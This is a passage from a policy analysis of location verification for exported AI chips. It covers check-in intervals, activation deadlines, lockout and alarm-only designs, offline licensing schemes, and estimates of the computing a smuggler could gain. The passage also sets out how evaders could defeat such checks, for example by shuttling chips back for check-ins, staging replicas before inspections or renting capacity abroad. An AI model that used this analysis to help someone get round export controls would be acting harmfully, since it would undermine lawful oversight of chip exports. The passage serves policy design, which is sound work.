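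The risks also accumulate with each trip. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each one-way trip has a 1% chance of seriously damaging the server and a separate 1% chance of ending in seizure at the border. The server would have about a 98% chance of getting through one trip, but only about a 62% chance of getting through 24. Seizures do happen. In Hsu's case, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

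An evader who never reconnects the chip avoids nearly all of this. In an alarm-only design the chip keeps working, so the evader moves it once and can use it all the time. The verifier learns within T + G that something is wrong, but a shell company that plans to disappear anyway has little reason to care.

A cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has more to lose, but it may not need to move any chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has reportedly told cloud providers that customers outside China must account for at least 51% of the computing services they sell, which implies that customers in China can rent some of the rest. A chip in Malaysia that serves a customer in China over the internet passes every location check.

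A delay-based check often can't distinguish between sites a few hundred kilometres apart, so an evader who moves a chip to a nearby building can let it check in from there. The evader only has to bring the chip back for check-ins after a longer move, and longer moves generally take more time and cross more borders, which makes shuttling harder.

The Super Micro allegations offer some indirect evidence about whether evaders would shuttle chips. When inspections approached, the defendants allegedly staged replicas in the warehouse instead of bringing real servers back from China. Replicas could fool inspectors who looked at labels, but they would fail attestation because they have no key to sign with. Electronic checks could therefore make returning the real chips more attractive than it was in 2025. Shuttling would also make more sense if chips stopped working without a fresh check-in, but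 only if each check-in let a chip run for much longer than the round trip took. For alarm-only designs, the claim that evaders would routinely shuttle chips looks weak, except perhaps for a few valuable servers with a check-in interval of a month or more.

### The gap before the first check-in

A delay-based check cannot detect a diversion in transit, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has the same limitation, since it can report on a machine only after the customer has installed the agent. A missing first check-in can still be informative, but only if the verifier knows when to expect it.

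An activation deadline would supply the missing date by requiring every exported chip to complete its first check-in within, say, 60 days of export. The ordinary interval would start from that check-in. Under the assumptions in the table, shipping and installing a new 4,000-chip cluster takes 14 to 47 days by air and 22 to 65 days by sea. Sixty days would be enough for most air shipments but tight for sea freight, and too short for a buyer whose building was behind schedule.

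The clock could start at export or at delivery. Delivery is fairer to the buyer, but the verifier would have to rely on warehouse receipts, which a front company can falsify. Avellar and Grunewald explain that exporters already have to file shipment details electronically with the US government before the goods leave. An overseas buyer also has less control over the export date.

A 60-day deadline would have made servers exported in mid-May 2025 overdue by mid-July, a few weeks before the manufacturer's audit in the Super Micro case and about five months before the Commerce Department's inspection. The servers would probably have been in China already, so the main benefit would have been holding back the next order. But the alleged purchases averaged about $100 million a month over 2024 and 2025, so about $200 million worth of servers could have gone out before the first deadline expired.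 At the pace of spring 2025, the figure would have been nearly $1.5 billion.

A verifier could narrow the gap by asking for a check-in on arrival, before the cluster is complete. The recipient would only have to connect each server to power and the internet long enough to answer a challenge. This would be extra work for honest buyers, and distributors would have to unpack stock that they meant to resell. If distributors were exempt, the next buyer would have to inherit the original deadline. Otherwise, a chain of resellers could postpone the check-in indefinitely.

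Spare chips would need an exemption too, but it could be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre in which about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, an operator with 2,000 chips would need about nine spares a year, so it would be hard to justify keeping several hundred boxed chips as spares.

An evader could meet the deadline by installing the chips, letting them check in and then shipping them elsewhere. The ordinary check-in interval would then apply, and the evader would have to remove the servers and reinstall them. The evader would also need a real data centre with enough power for the chips, which a false lease can't provide.

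## What a chip does when its check-ins stop

If an evader ships a chip away after its first check-in, the chip will eventually miss a later one. How much this hurts the evader depends on the chip's lapse behaviour, which is what it does once the check-in interval and the grace period have run out. The chip may keep working while the verifier gets an alert, or it may slow down, lose its fast links to other chips, or stop. It cannot distinguish smuggling from a cut cable, so its lapse behaviour also affects honest operators who lose contact.

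### Four lapse behaviours

In an alarm-only design, an innocent failure mostly burdens the verifier, whose staff must write, phone or visit to find out what happened while the operator's work carries on. If one chip in 1,000 goes silent for an innocent reason each month, a verifier watching 100,000 chips, about as many as Fleet Intelligence monitors, would have 100 such cases a month to investigate. A dishonest operator keeps full use of the chip and can gain time by claiming an outage.

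A staged slowdown shifts some of the burden to the operator. If the early stages are mild, an honest operator can fix the fault before losing much. Large training runs are an exception, because their chips regularly exchange results and wait for each other, so one slow chip can hold back all the rest. If each chip in a 4,000-chip run had an independent one in 10,000 chance of wrongly lapsing at a renewal, the chance of at least one lapse would be 33%. An evader can keep running chips at the speed allowed in the last stage. At 10% of full speed, a chip does the equivalent of about 36 full days of work a year.

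Cutting the bandwidth between chips affects training much more than other uses. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call high-bandwidth communication a key requirement for training the most advanced models in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, and they discuss ways to meter and cap it. They also suggest that an unlicensed chip could lose one capability, such as memory transfers, and keep the others. Applying that idea to the links between chips goes slightly beyond their paper. An honest lab in the middle of a training run would lose about as much as if its chips had stopped, while a company running small models that each fit on one chip might barely notice. A smuggled cluster would become a collection of separate chips, useful for running small models but poor for training a large one.

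A lockout stops a chip from doing useful work until the verifier authorises it again, so an evader gets nothing more from the chip. Claiming an outage no longer helps, because the operator now has to go to the verifier instead of waiting for a visit. Honest operators suffer nearly all the harm from a failure, even one in the verifier's own servers. A lockout also gives power to anyone who can block authorisations, such as a hacker who takes the licensing service offline or a government that wants leverage over foreign customers. Nvidia has responded to fears of such control by insisting that its chips have no kill switch.

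Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That safeguard is awkward to apply to a lockout, because a lockout takes effect when nobody acts. The parties would have to share the power to issue authorisations, and if all of them had to agree, any one could stop everyone's chips by withholding its signature. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, mentions that authorisations could require signatures from a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds. His aim is to protect against a stolen key, but with at least three regulators, a two-thirds rule would also prevent any one of them from blocking authorisations.

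### Offline licensing

The main published designs for a lockout are versions of offline licensing, which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed as a tool of AI governance in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, describe the scheme, a licence is a small digital file that permits a chip to do a certain amount of computing. It is unrelated to the export licences that BIS grants. A meter records how much of the permitted computing the chip has done. When the chip reaches the limit, a throttling action shuts it down or reduces its performance until the operator supplies another licence.

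The licence provider signs each licence file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature using a public key that the chip's owner can't alter. The chip therefore doesn't need a connection while it works. The scheme is called offline because the operator can fetch a licence on another computer and carry it over.

The meter could count running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory. The choice affects which users run out first. A meter on traffic between chips would mostly restrict work spread over many chips, while one on energy would restrict any heavy use.

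This exchange doesn't measure where the chip is, so a chip in the wrong country would still run if it had a valid licence. To enforce location, the verifier would have to issue each licence only after a timed check-in or an inspection. Petrie suggests that licence applications could include the chip's location, and that a regulator who found chips missing in a random inspection could stop issuing licences for them. But the owner could lie in an application, so the verifier would have to rely mainly on inspections or check-ins to establish location.

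### Licences for clock cycles

Petrie's 2024 paper turns offline licensing into a minimal design that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. It meters clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use. The design works as follows:

1. When the chip starts up, it verifies that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the firmware isn't an older version without the licensing code.
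2. It searches its permanent memory for an unused licence. The licence must name that particular chip, carry the regulator's signature and have a higher number than any licence the chip has used before.
3. If there isn't one, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
4. If there is one, the chip records the licence's number, so that nobody can use it again, and adds the permitted cycles to its meter.
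5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a modern GPU, would use them up in about 7.7 days.

An honest operator could load several licences in advance to keep its chips running through an outage, but four of the example licences would also keep a diverted chip running for a month. To limit stockpiling, the regulator could issue more licences only after receiving attestation that the chip had used its earlier ones.

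Under this design, restarts are a problem for honest operators. When the chip loses power, it loses the unused part of its current licence, although stored licences that it hasn't started remain valid. Each restart therefore uses up another licence, and the chip has to keep a record of every licence it has used. Petrie would ideally keep this record in fuses on the chip, which nobody can reset, but estimates that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If 100 were free and each licence took one, the chip could use a licence every 18 days for five years. A chip that restarted once a week would need at least one licence a week and would run out of fuses in less than two years.

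Petrie's remedy is to make each licence larger, which helps a chip that runs continuously but not one that restarts often. It also lets a diverted chip do more computing. Alternatively, he suggests that the chip generate a request containing random data each time it starts, and that the regulator sign and return it. The chip then needs no record of old licences, but it can't resume work after a restart until the regulator answers.

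In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months. Nvidia's product documents imply that the H100 already has the necessary security features, though it isn't clear how much protected memory is free. Petrie argues that the modifications might be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip wouldn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

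Getting the update onto chips that customers already own would be harder. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty, or of favourable treatment for future export licences. Neither would matter much to someone who holds smuggled chips and doesn't expect to buy legally again. He also acknowledges that the design is vulnerable to physical attacks, although he expects these to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

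### Off-switches spread across the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes countering the physical attacks by building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, only if it has current authorisation. An attacker who defeated a few blocks would still have a chip that gave wrong answers.

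A block first generates a random number, which the chip passes to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. Petrie compares this to a dead man's switch, because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected.

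Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Space on the chip is therefore not the main obstacle. The volume of licences might be a bigger one. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, which would come to eight million licences a day for a cluster of 4,000 chips. Licences are small files that software could handle automatically, but the service issuing them would have to be very dependable.

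The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on. A chip that is unplugged and moved therefore won't work at its new site without fresh licences, even if it had plenty of allowance left before the move. If an honest data centre lost power, all 4,000 chips in the example would also restart with no allowance, and the cluster would need four million licences to return to normal. To cope with network failures, Petrie proposes licences that last for days and emergency delivery by satellite or hand-carried storage devices. Longer licences would help a cluster that lost only its connection, but not one that had just restarted.

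### Time leases and work allowances

The time lease in the 5G proposal ends on a set date. Both of Petrie's designs instead use a work allowance, which permits a set amount of computation no matter when the chip does it.

Suppose an evader unplugs a chip just after it receives a 30-day permission, then takes ten days to move it. If the permission is a time lease, it keeps running during the move, so 20 days remain when the chip arrives. If the permission is a work allowance big enough for 30 days of continuous use, the chip uses none of it in transit, so all 30 days remain. In general, a time lease of L days leaves L − t days after a move of t days, or none if the move takes longer than the lease. The length of the move doesn't affect a work allowance.

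The difference between time leases and work allowances is greatest for large clusters. Moving 4,000 chips by air could take 40 days, which is about the middle of the range estimated earlier. A 30-day time lease would expire before the cluster arrived, but a work allowance would still cover a month of computing.

These figures assume that a time lease has a clock that runs without power and that a work allowance survives the loss of power. The results change a lot if either assumption fails:

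| Type of 30-day permission | Usable days after a 10-day move | Usable days after a 40-day move |
|---|---|---|
| Time lease, clock runs without power | 20 | 0 |
| Time lease, clock stops without power | 30 | 30 |
| Work allowance that survives power loss | 30 | 30 |
| Petrie's firmware design, licence already in use | 0 | 0 |
| Petrie's firmware design, stored licence not yet started | 30 | 30 |
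| Petrie's security blocks | 0 | 0 |

A work allowance is easier on an honest operator who has to shut down for repairs or keep spare chips in storage, because it doesn't shrink while the chips are idle. But it doesn't give the verifier a date by which the chip must renew. If the meter counts operations, a chip working at 40% of capacity takes 75 days to use an allowance that would last 30 days at full capacity, and a chip in a warehouse never uses it. The verifier could still set a calendar deadline for check-ins and raise an alarm when a chip misses it. The chip wouldn't need a clock for this, because the verifier would use its own.

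### Trusted clocks and lasting counters

To enforce a time lease, a chip needs a clock that its owner can't change and that keeps running while the chip is powered off in transit. If the clock stops with the power, a chip that is switched off with 30 days left on its lease will still have 30 days left when it restarts ten days later. The lease then limits only how long the chip runs. The host computer's ordinary clock won't work because the owner can set it.

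O'Gara and colleagues discuss, as a subject for research, giving AI chips a protected real-time clock. A battery inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would keep the clock running through restarts, shipping and storage. The clock would have to stay accurate as temperature and pressure changed, and resist attempts to speed it up or slow it down. They suggest that a complete loss of power, such as when the battery dies, could trigger the same response as tampering, which might include deleting the chip's private keys. An honest owner who stored a spare chip for too long could then find that it no longer worked. If a dead battery had no consequences, the time lease would offer little protection against someone willing to wait for the battery to run out.

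The chip could instead get the time from a trusted server whenever it powers on. It would then not need the battery, but it would have to contact the server before starting work, which is close to requiring a check-in at every restart.

A work allowance doesn't need a clock, but it does need a record of how much of it the chip has used. If a power cut returned that record to an earlier value, the owner could use part of the allowance twice. If a power cut erased the unused allowance instead, as in both of Petrie's designs, an honest operator would lose work the chip was still allowed to do. Keeping the record exact through a power cut requires what O'Gara and colleagues call a monotonic counter, which can only go up and holds its value without power.

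A chip performs far too many operations to record each one in permanent memory, because flash memory is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count of operations at regular intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that holds just enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. A simpler counter could save the count hourly and add a full hour at each restart. An honest operator would then lose at most an hour per restart, or about 0.14% of a 30-day allowance, which is much less than losing the rest of a licence.

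### What exists today

Petrie published both designs as proposals, without a prototype. The firmware version would reuse features that manufacturers already build into AI chips, including firmware signature checks and attestation keys. The security blocks would have to go into a new chip at the design stage.

Current chips also count operations and data transfers, but users can reset those counters, so O'Gara and colleagues distinguish them from the secure meters that licensing would need. They cite Intel On Demand, which sells licences to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip, as a deployed example of licensing. Nvidia provides the closest precedent on GPUs.

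### Nvidia's virtual GPU licences

Nvidia's virtual GPU software lets virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server) use a physical GPU. Customers need licences for the virtual workstations, desktops and applications they run this way. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, for version 16 of the software, describes how a machine borrows a licence from a licence server when it boots and returns it when it shuts down. The lease lasts one day by default, and an administrator can set it to anything from ten minutes to seven days. When the lease ends, the machine has to obtain a new licence. The machine must reach the server at boot, but with the default lease it can then run offline for up to a day before its user gets a warning about expiry.

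If the machine can't get a licence, the GPU still starts at full capability, and the machine keeps retrying. After 20 minutes without a licence, the software limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs, including AI. After 24 hours, the limit drops to three frames a second and CUDA stops working. According to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, acquiring a licence removes the restrictions, though programs started during the slowdown may need a restart.

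Both periods start when the machine boots and loads its driver, not when a lease ends. An export-control scheme would have to count from the last valid authorisation and keep that record through a restart. It would probably also need a different default from Nvidia's software, which gives an unlicensed machine full performance and then gradually reduces it. A chip with either of Petrie's designs does nothing until it receives a licence.

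To stop anyone from turning a clock back, the system refuses a licence to any machine whose clock differs from the server's by more than ten minutes. NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026) lists a common innocent cause of the mismatch, the failure of one of the two computers to adjust for daylight saving time. NVIDIA classes the resulting error as "Not a bug". The comparison works only while the machine is in contact with the server, so it doesn't solve the problem of keeping time on a chip stored offline in a crate.

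Honest customers run into other faults too. According to NVIDIA's *Default client configuration token folder missing on Windows client VMs*, some air-gapped Windows machines fail to get a licence because they lack the certificates needed to verify timestamps. NVIDIA (2025) also warns that a machine that often crashes or loses power can hold its licence for seven days, and that enough such machines can leave no licences for others. The recommended fix is a shorter lease, which releases licences sooner but also shortens the network outage that each machine can survive.

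Nvidia's licence system lets customers stay offline for long periods. They can run a licence server on their own premises, disconnected from Nvidia, or install a licence file directly on an air-gapped machine. According to Nvidia, the file that a customer downloads for a disconnected server has been valid for three years since version 3.4 of the system. A virtual machine could therefore renew its licence every day from a server that has not contacted Nvidia for two years. If an export-control verifier allowed the same arrangement, a chip that checked in daily with a local server could go up to three years without any contact between that server and the verifier.

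Such a long gap makes sense for a system that protects revenue and whose customers mostly comply. They generally bought their GPUs openly and want to stay on good terms with the supplier. For some uses, Nvidia doesn't enforce the licence in software and relies on the user agreement. Nvidia can tolerate a little cheating, because a customer who cheats saves only the price of a software licence. Someone using a smuggled chip gets hardware that no one could legally have sold them, and has no good standing with Nvidia to lose.

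## How much computing an evader gains before detection or lockout

People buy smuggled chips for the computing they will do, so computing is also a natural measure of what an evader gains from a long check-in interval or a mild lapse behaviour. The calculation needs four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of operations it uses, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice.

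Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training, but with an asterisk. According to the footnote, which the reseller Colfax reproduces, the speed is half as high without sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros. That leaves about 989 trillion for ordinary training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 = 3.4 × 10^23 operations a day

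The Rubin, the newest chip on sale, is about four times as fast. Nvidia lists it at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second without sparsity.

| Time running | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 44 days | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 1 year | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The 44-day row is for the earlier example of a 30-day interval and a 14-day grace period, with chips that leave just after a check-in and start work at once. If check-in dates were spread evenly over the month, the chips would have an average of 29 days left, and 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.0 × 10^25 operations before they all lapsed.

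Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, a 2026 paper on network faults, cites 55.2% for a ByteDance system with 12,288 GPUs, the highest figure it gives for a large cluster. In much smaller runs on H100s, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured an average of 35.7% for simple models and 22.0% for models divided into 32 specialised parts. Across that range, 10,000 H100s would perform between 0.6 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. The number format can matter more than utilisation. Nvidia rates the Rubin more than four times as fast in an 8-bit format as in the format used for the table, so an evader who could train entirely in 8 bits at the same utilisation would perform more than four times as many operations as the table shows.

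### Comparison with known models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimates how many operations went into well-known models. The last two columns below show how long 10,000 chips would take to perform the same number.

| Model | Estimated operations | Actual length of run | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days | 61 days | 15 days |
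| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days | 111 days | 27 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Not listed | 187 days | 46 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Not listed | 4 years | 1 year |

In 44 days, 10,000 H100s could do about 72% of the computing used to train GPT-4. The estimated 14,500 chips that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 could have done all of it in about 42 days, if they were all H100s in a single cluster. The 1,040 B300 chips in the Taiwanese prosecution would need about 260 days at 2,250 trillion operations a second each, the speed that the cloud company Verda lists for that chip.

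These estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI has published two figures for Grok 3: 3.5 × 10^26 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. When it infers a model's training compute from benchmark scores, as it did for GPT-4.5, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The comparison is also dated. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but there seem to be no firm published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those models may well have used more computing, since Epoch AI finds that the amount used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be about 0.6% of that.

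But an evader can match GPT-4 with fewer operations than its developers used, because training methods have improved. Epoch AI estimates that these improvements cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year, with a range of two to six. If that rate held from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2026, matching it would take about 60 times less computing, or one day on 10,000 H100s. At the low end of the range, it would take about five days. This is a long extrapolation, and it assumes that the evader knows the best methods. Using more operations also doesn't guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reviewers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some suspect that it lacked other developers' better methods.

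### Why finishing one run is too narrow a test

One way to choose a check-in interval is to make it shorter than a frontier training run. Epoch AI lists 100 days for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 90 for Grok 3, close to the figures for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 3, runs would last about five and a half months by the end of 2026, although the newest run on Epoch AI's list dates from July 2025. Epoch AI expects the growth to stop at around nine months, because beyond that a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. A lockout after 44 days would interrupt a run of any of these lengths.

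However, interruptions are routine in large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because its software regularly saved the model's state as a checkpoint and could restart from the latest one. Smaller clusters also fail often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company's continual monitoring software detected a lost GPU in ten seconds, compared with about ten minutes by default.

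A checkpoint is a file, so a developer can copy it to other chips. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports moving two small training runs to faster GPUs partway through to save time. A frontier run could be moved to a different cluster in the same way, though it would take more engineering. A lockout would stop an evader's chips without destroying the work they had done. Two batches of 10,000 H100s, used one after the other for 44 days each, could together perform 3.0 × 10^25 operations on a single model, more than GPT-4 needed. An evader might also use several sites at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that groups of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together.

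The evader's constraint is then money. In one alleged smuggling order, a server with eight H100s cost $280,000, or $35,000 per chip. At that price, a batch of 10,000 chips costs $350 million, and under a lockout the evader would have to buy a new batch every 44 days.

Many useful training runs would also fit within the interval. 01.AI trained its Yi-Lightning language model in 30 days with an estimated 1.5 × 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s could perform in 44 days. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, took 20 days and about 4 × 10^22 operations to train. A hundred H100s could perform that many operations in 12 days.

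Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, needs far less computing. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), most training runs took 12 to 24 hours, and all the experiments together used 2,000 to 2,500 GPU-hours. One server with eight similar GPUs could do that in under two weeks. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), training, testing and data preparation for three sizes of model took about 15 days in total on a workstation with four GPUs. An evader can start from a strong, openly available model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed the best such model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. No practical check-in interval would be short enough to prevent such work.

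Chips are also valuable for work other than training. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users). In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, and many experiments are short. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

Rental prices give a rough value for a day of use. In its cost estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed $1.90 to $2.20 an hour for an H100. At those rates, 10,000 chips are worth about half a million dollars a day. Over 44 days, each chip would earn $2,000 to $2,300, or about 6% of its $35,000 price. Earning the rest would take roughly two years of continuous rental, before paying for electricity. Scarce computing may rent for more in China. But at anything near these rates, an evader who wanted to serve customers would lose heavily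 under a lockout, and could profit under an alarm-only design because the chips would still be working two years later.

### The share of a chip's life

Suppose a chip has a useful life of five years, or 1,825 days. If it leaves just after a check-in and stops when the grace period ends, the evader gets

(T + G) / 1,825

of its life. For 44 days, that is 2.4%. In an alarm-only design the evader can have all of it, unless someone recovers the chip. The table adds an intermediate case in which the authorities find and remove the chip 180 days after the alert.

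| T + G | Lockout | Alarm-only, recovered after 180 days | Alarm-only, never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 0.5% | 10% | 100% |
| 44 days | 2.4% | 12% | 100% |
| 104 days | 5.7% | 16% | 100% |

The five-year chip life is an assumption. If chips lasted four years, 44 days would be 3.0% of their life. Under a time lease, the time spent moving the chips would reduce the share. A 4,000-chip cluster that took at least 19 days to move by air would have at most 25 days left, or 1.4% of a five-year life, and might have none.

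A chip's early days of use are worth more than its later ones because newer chips provide more computing per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 each year. If the value of a day's use falls at that rate, the first 44 days account for about 4.6% of the chip's five-year value. That is almost double their share of the five years, but still small.

Estimates of total smuggling show how much more computing evaders could gain if an alarm goes unanswered than if their chips lock. Epoch AI compared customs records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. It considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $35,000 each, $3 billion would buy about 86,000 H100s. These could perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations if they locked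 after 44 days, or 5.4 × 10^27 if they ran for five years, which is about ten times the computing used to train Grok 4. The chips would belong to many owners, so nobody could use all of that computing to train one model.

### Does the consequence matter more than the interval?

The table suggests that what happens after a chip stops checking in matters more than how often it has to check in. Cutting T + G from 104 days to nine makes no difference if the chip keeps working and nobody recovers it, whereas adding a lockout cuts the evader's share from 100% to 5.7% even with the longest interval. The argument is convincing for chips that serve customers over several years, but much less so for an evader with one job to finish. It also depends on some assumptions that may not hold.

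One is that the lockout works. If a fraction p of evaders found a way to keep their chips running for good, the average share of life under a lockout would be

p + (1 − p) × (T + G) / 1,825

With p at 10% and T + G at 44 days, the average is 12%, about the same as for an alarm followed by recovery after six months. Reducing T + G to nine days would lower it only to 10%. Here too, the reliability of the lockout matters more than the interval, and nobody has tested Petrie's designs against a determined owner. An unreliable lockout would also burden honest operators as much as a reliable one.

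The argument also assumes that nobody recovers chips after an alarm. Once a chip is in China, US agents can't seize it without Chinese cooperation. The public record supports the assumption only indirectly. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in the cases they cite, investigators reconstructed the diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. One set of alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025, and prosecutors brought charges in August 2025. A chip smuggled at the start could have been in use for nearly three years by then. Nobody has published data on how long diverted chips stay in use.

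Recovery is more plausible in a country that cooperates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes more inspectors and tamper-evident cameras in data centres, which could shorten the delay between an alarm and a visit. If the authorities recovered every chip within a week of the alarm, an alarm-only design with a 44-day limit would give the evader at most 51 days of computing, seven more than a lockout would.

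In an alarm-only design, a shorter interval can limit how many chips an evader gets, because an alarm that comes too late to recover chips can still stop the next shipment. The alleged Super Micro purchases ran at about $100 million a month. At that pace, cutting T + G from 104 days to 44 could have stopped about $200 million of further purchases, or some 5,700 chips at $35,000 each, if the supplier acted on the alert and the buyer couldn't start again under another name.

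#### Evaders who need only one run

For an evader who wants the chips only to train one model, the relevant measure is the number of chips needed, not the share of a chip's life. Under a lockout, the evader has to finish within T + G days or find more chips, so a shorter interval requires more chips. A training run as large as GPT-4's would need about 5,900 H100s with a limit of 104 days, 14,000 with 44 days and 68,000 with nine days. At $35,000 each, those chips would cost about $200 million, $490 million and $2.4 billion. These figures ignore the time spent moving chips, so the real requirement under a time lease would be higher.

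A shorter interval therefore has a large effect on mid-sized runs, but only if the design includes a lockout. In an alarm-only design, the same evader could use 5,900 chips for 104 days regardless of the interval. The interval hardly matters for fine-tuning under either design, because a few servers can finish within days. A lockout can't prevent the use of a finished model, since its owner can copy it and run it on other chips.

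Renting would usually be cheaper. At about $2 an hour per chip, 14,000 H100s would cost about $30 million for 44 days. A buyer who instead spends $490 million on hardware that will soon stop working must have a strong reason to avoid cloud companies, such as secrecy or a legal ban on renting.

#### Resale

Resale widens the difference between the two designs. Little public information exists on second-hand prices for smuggled chips, so these numbers are only illustrative. If the one-run evader could resell 14,000 working chips for half of what they cost, the run would cost $245 million instead of $490 million. Under a lockout, informed buyers would pay little more than the value of the days left before the chips lock, plus something for spare parts or the chance of defeating the lock.

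That would also reduce what a smuggler could charge. The effect might take time, because a middleman who is paid on delivery loses nothing when the chips later stop working, and the first customers might not know what they were buying. Lawful owners would also find it harder to resell chips, since a second-hand buyer would need the verifier's approval before the chips were worth anything. An owner could also report working chips as broken and sell them on. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to counter this with verified decommissioning, in which someone confirms the disposal of every chip declared inoperable or obsolete.

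The loss of resale value would deter a business more than a government that wanted a particular model and could afford to discard the hardware. For such a government, the number of chips it could obtain and the number of days they ran before lockout would limit the size of the model.

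## What a verifier can infer from a silent chip

In an alarm-only design, a missed check-in stops an evader only if someone interprets it correctly and acts on it. The verifier has little information for doing so. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*, which draws on the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum and on analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists inactive chips among the limits of location checks. In an interview with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, who with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote CSET's 2026 report on tracking AI chips, concedes that ping-based checks have "serious limitations". He still considers them the most viable of the methods the three reviewed.

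### Why chips go silent

Most lawful causes of silence are mundane. A chip may have failed or be stored as a spare, or its operator may have shut down the rack to repair the cooling. According to IAPS, most AI chips can't run the location protocol themselves, so the host machine's ordinary processor runs it for them. If that processor fails in a server with eight GPUs, all eight go silent even though none is faulty. Firewalls also typically block the verifier's pings unless an operator configures the network to let them through, and a later change to the settings could block them again.

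The verifier's own equipment can also fail or come under attack. IAPS proposes giving each chip several landmark addresses to reduce this risk, and notes that most attacks that flood a server with traffic last only hours.

Resale and retirement are harder to deal with because the silence may be permanent. A buyer may keep a second-hand chip in a warehouse for months, and a retired chip never checks in again. IAPS would require owners to report both events.

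A verifier can't tell the unlawful causes apart from silence alone. Someone may have shipped the chip to China, or sold it to a buyer that the export authorisation doesn't cover. An operator might also leave the chip in its registered rack but disconnect it to hide what it is computing. Some owners will break a reporting rule without diverting anything, for example by throwing away a dead server and forgetting to report it.

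### How likely is diversion?

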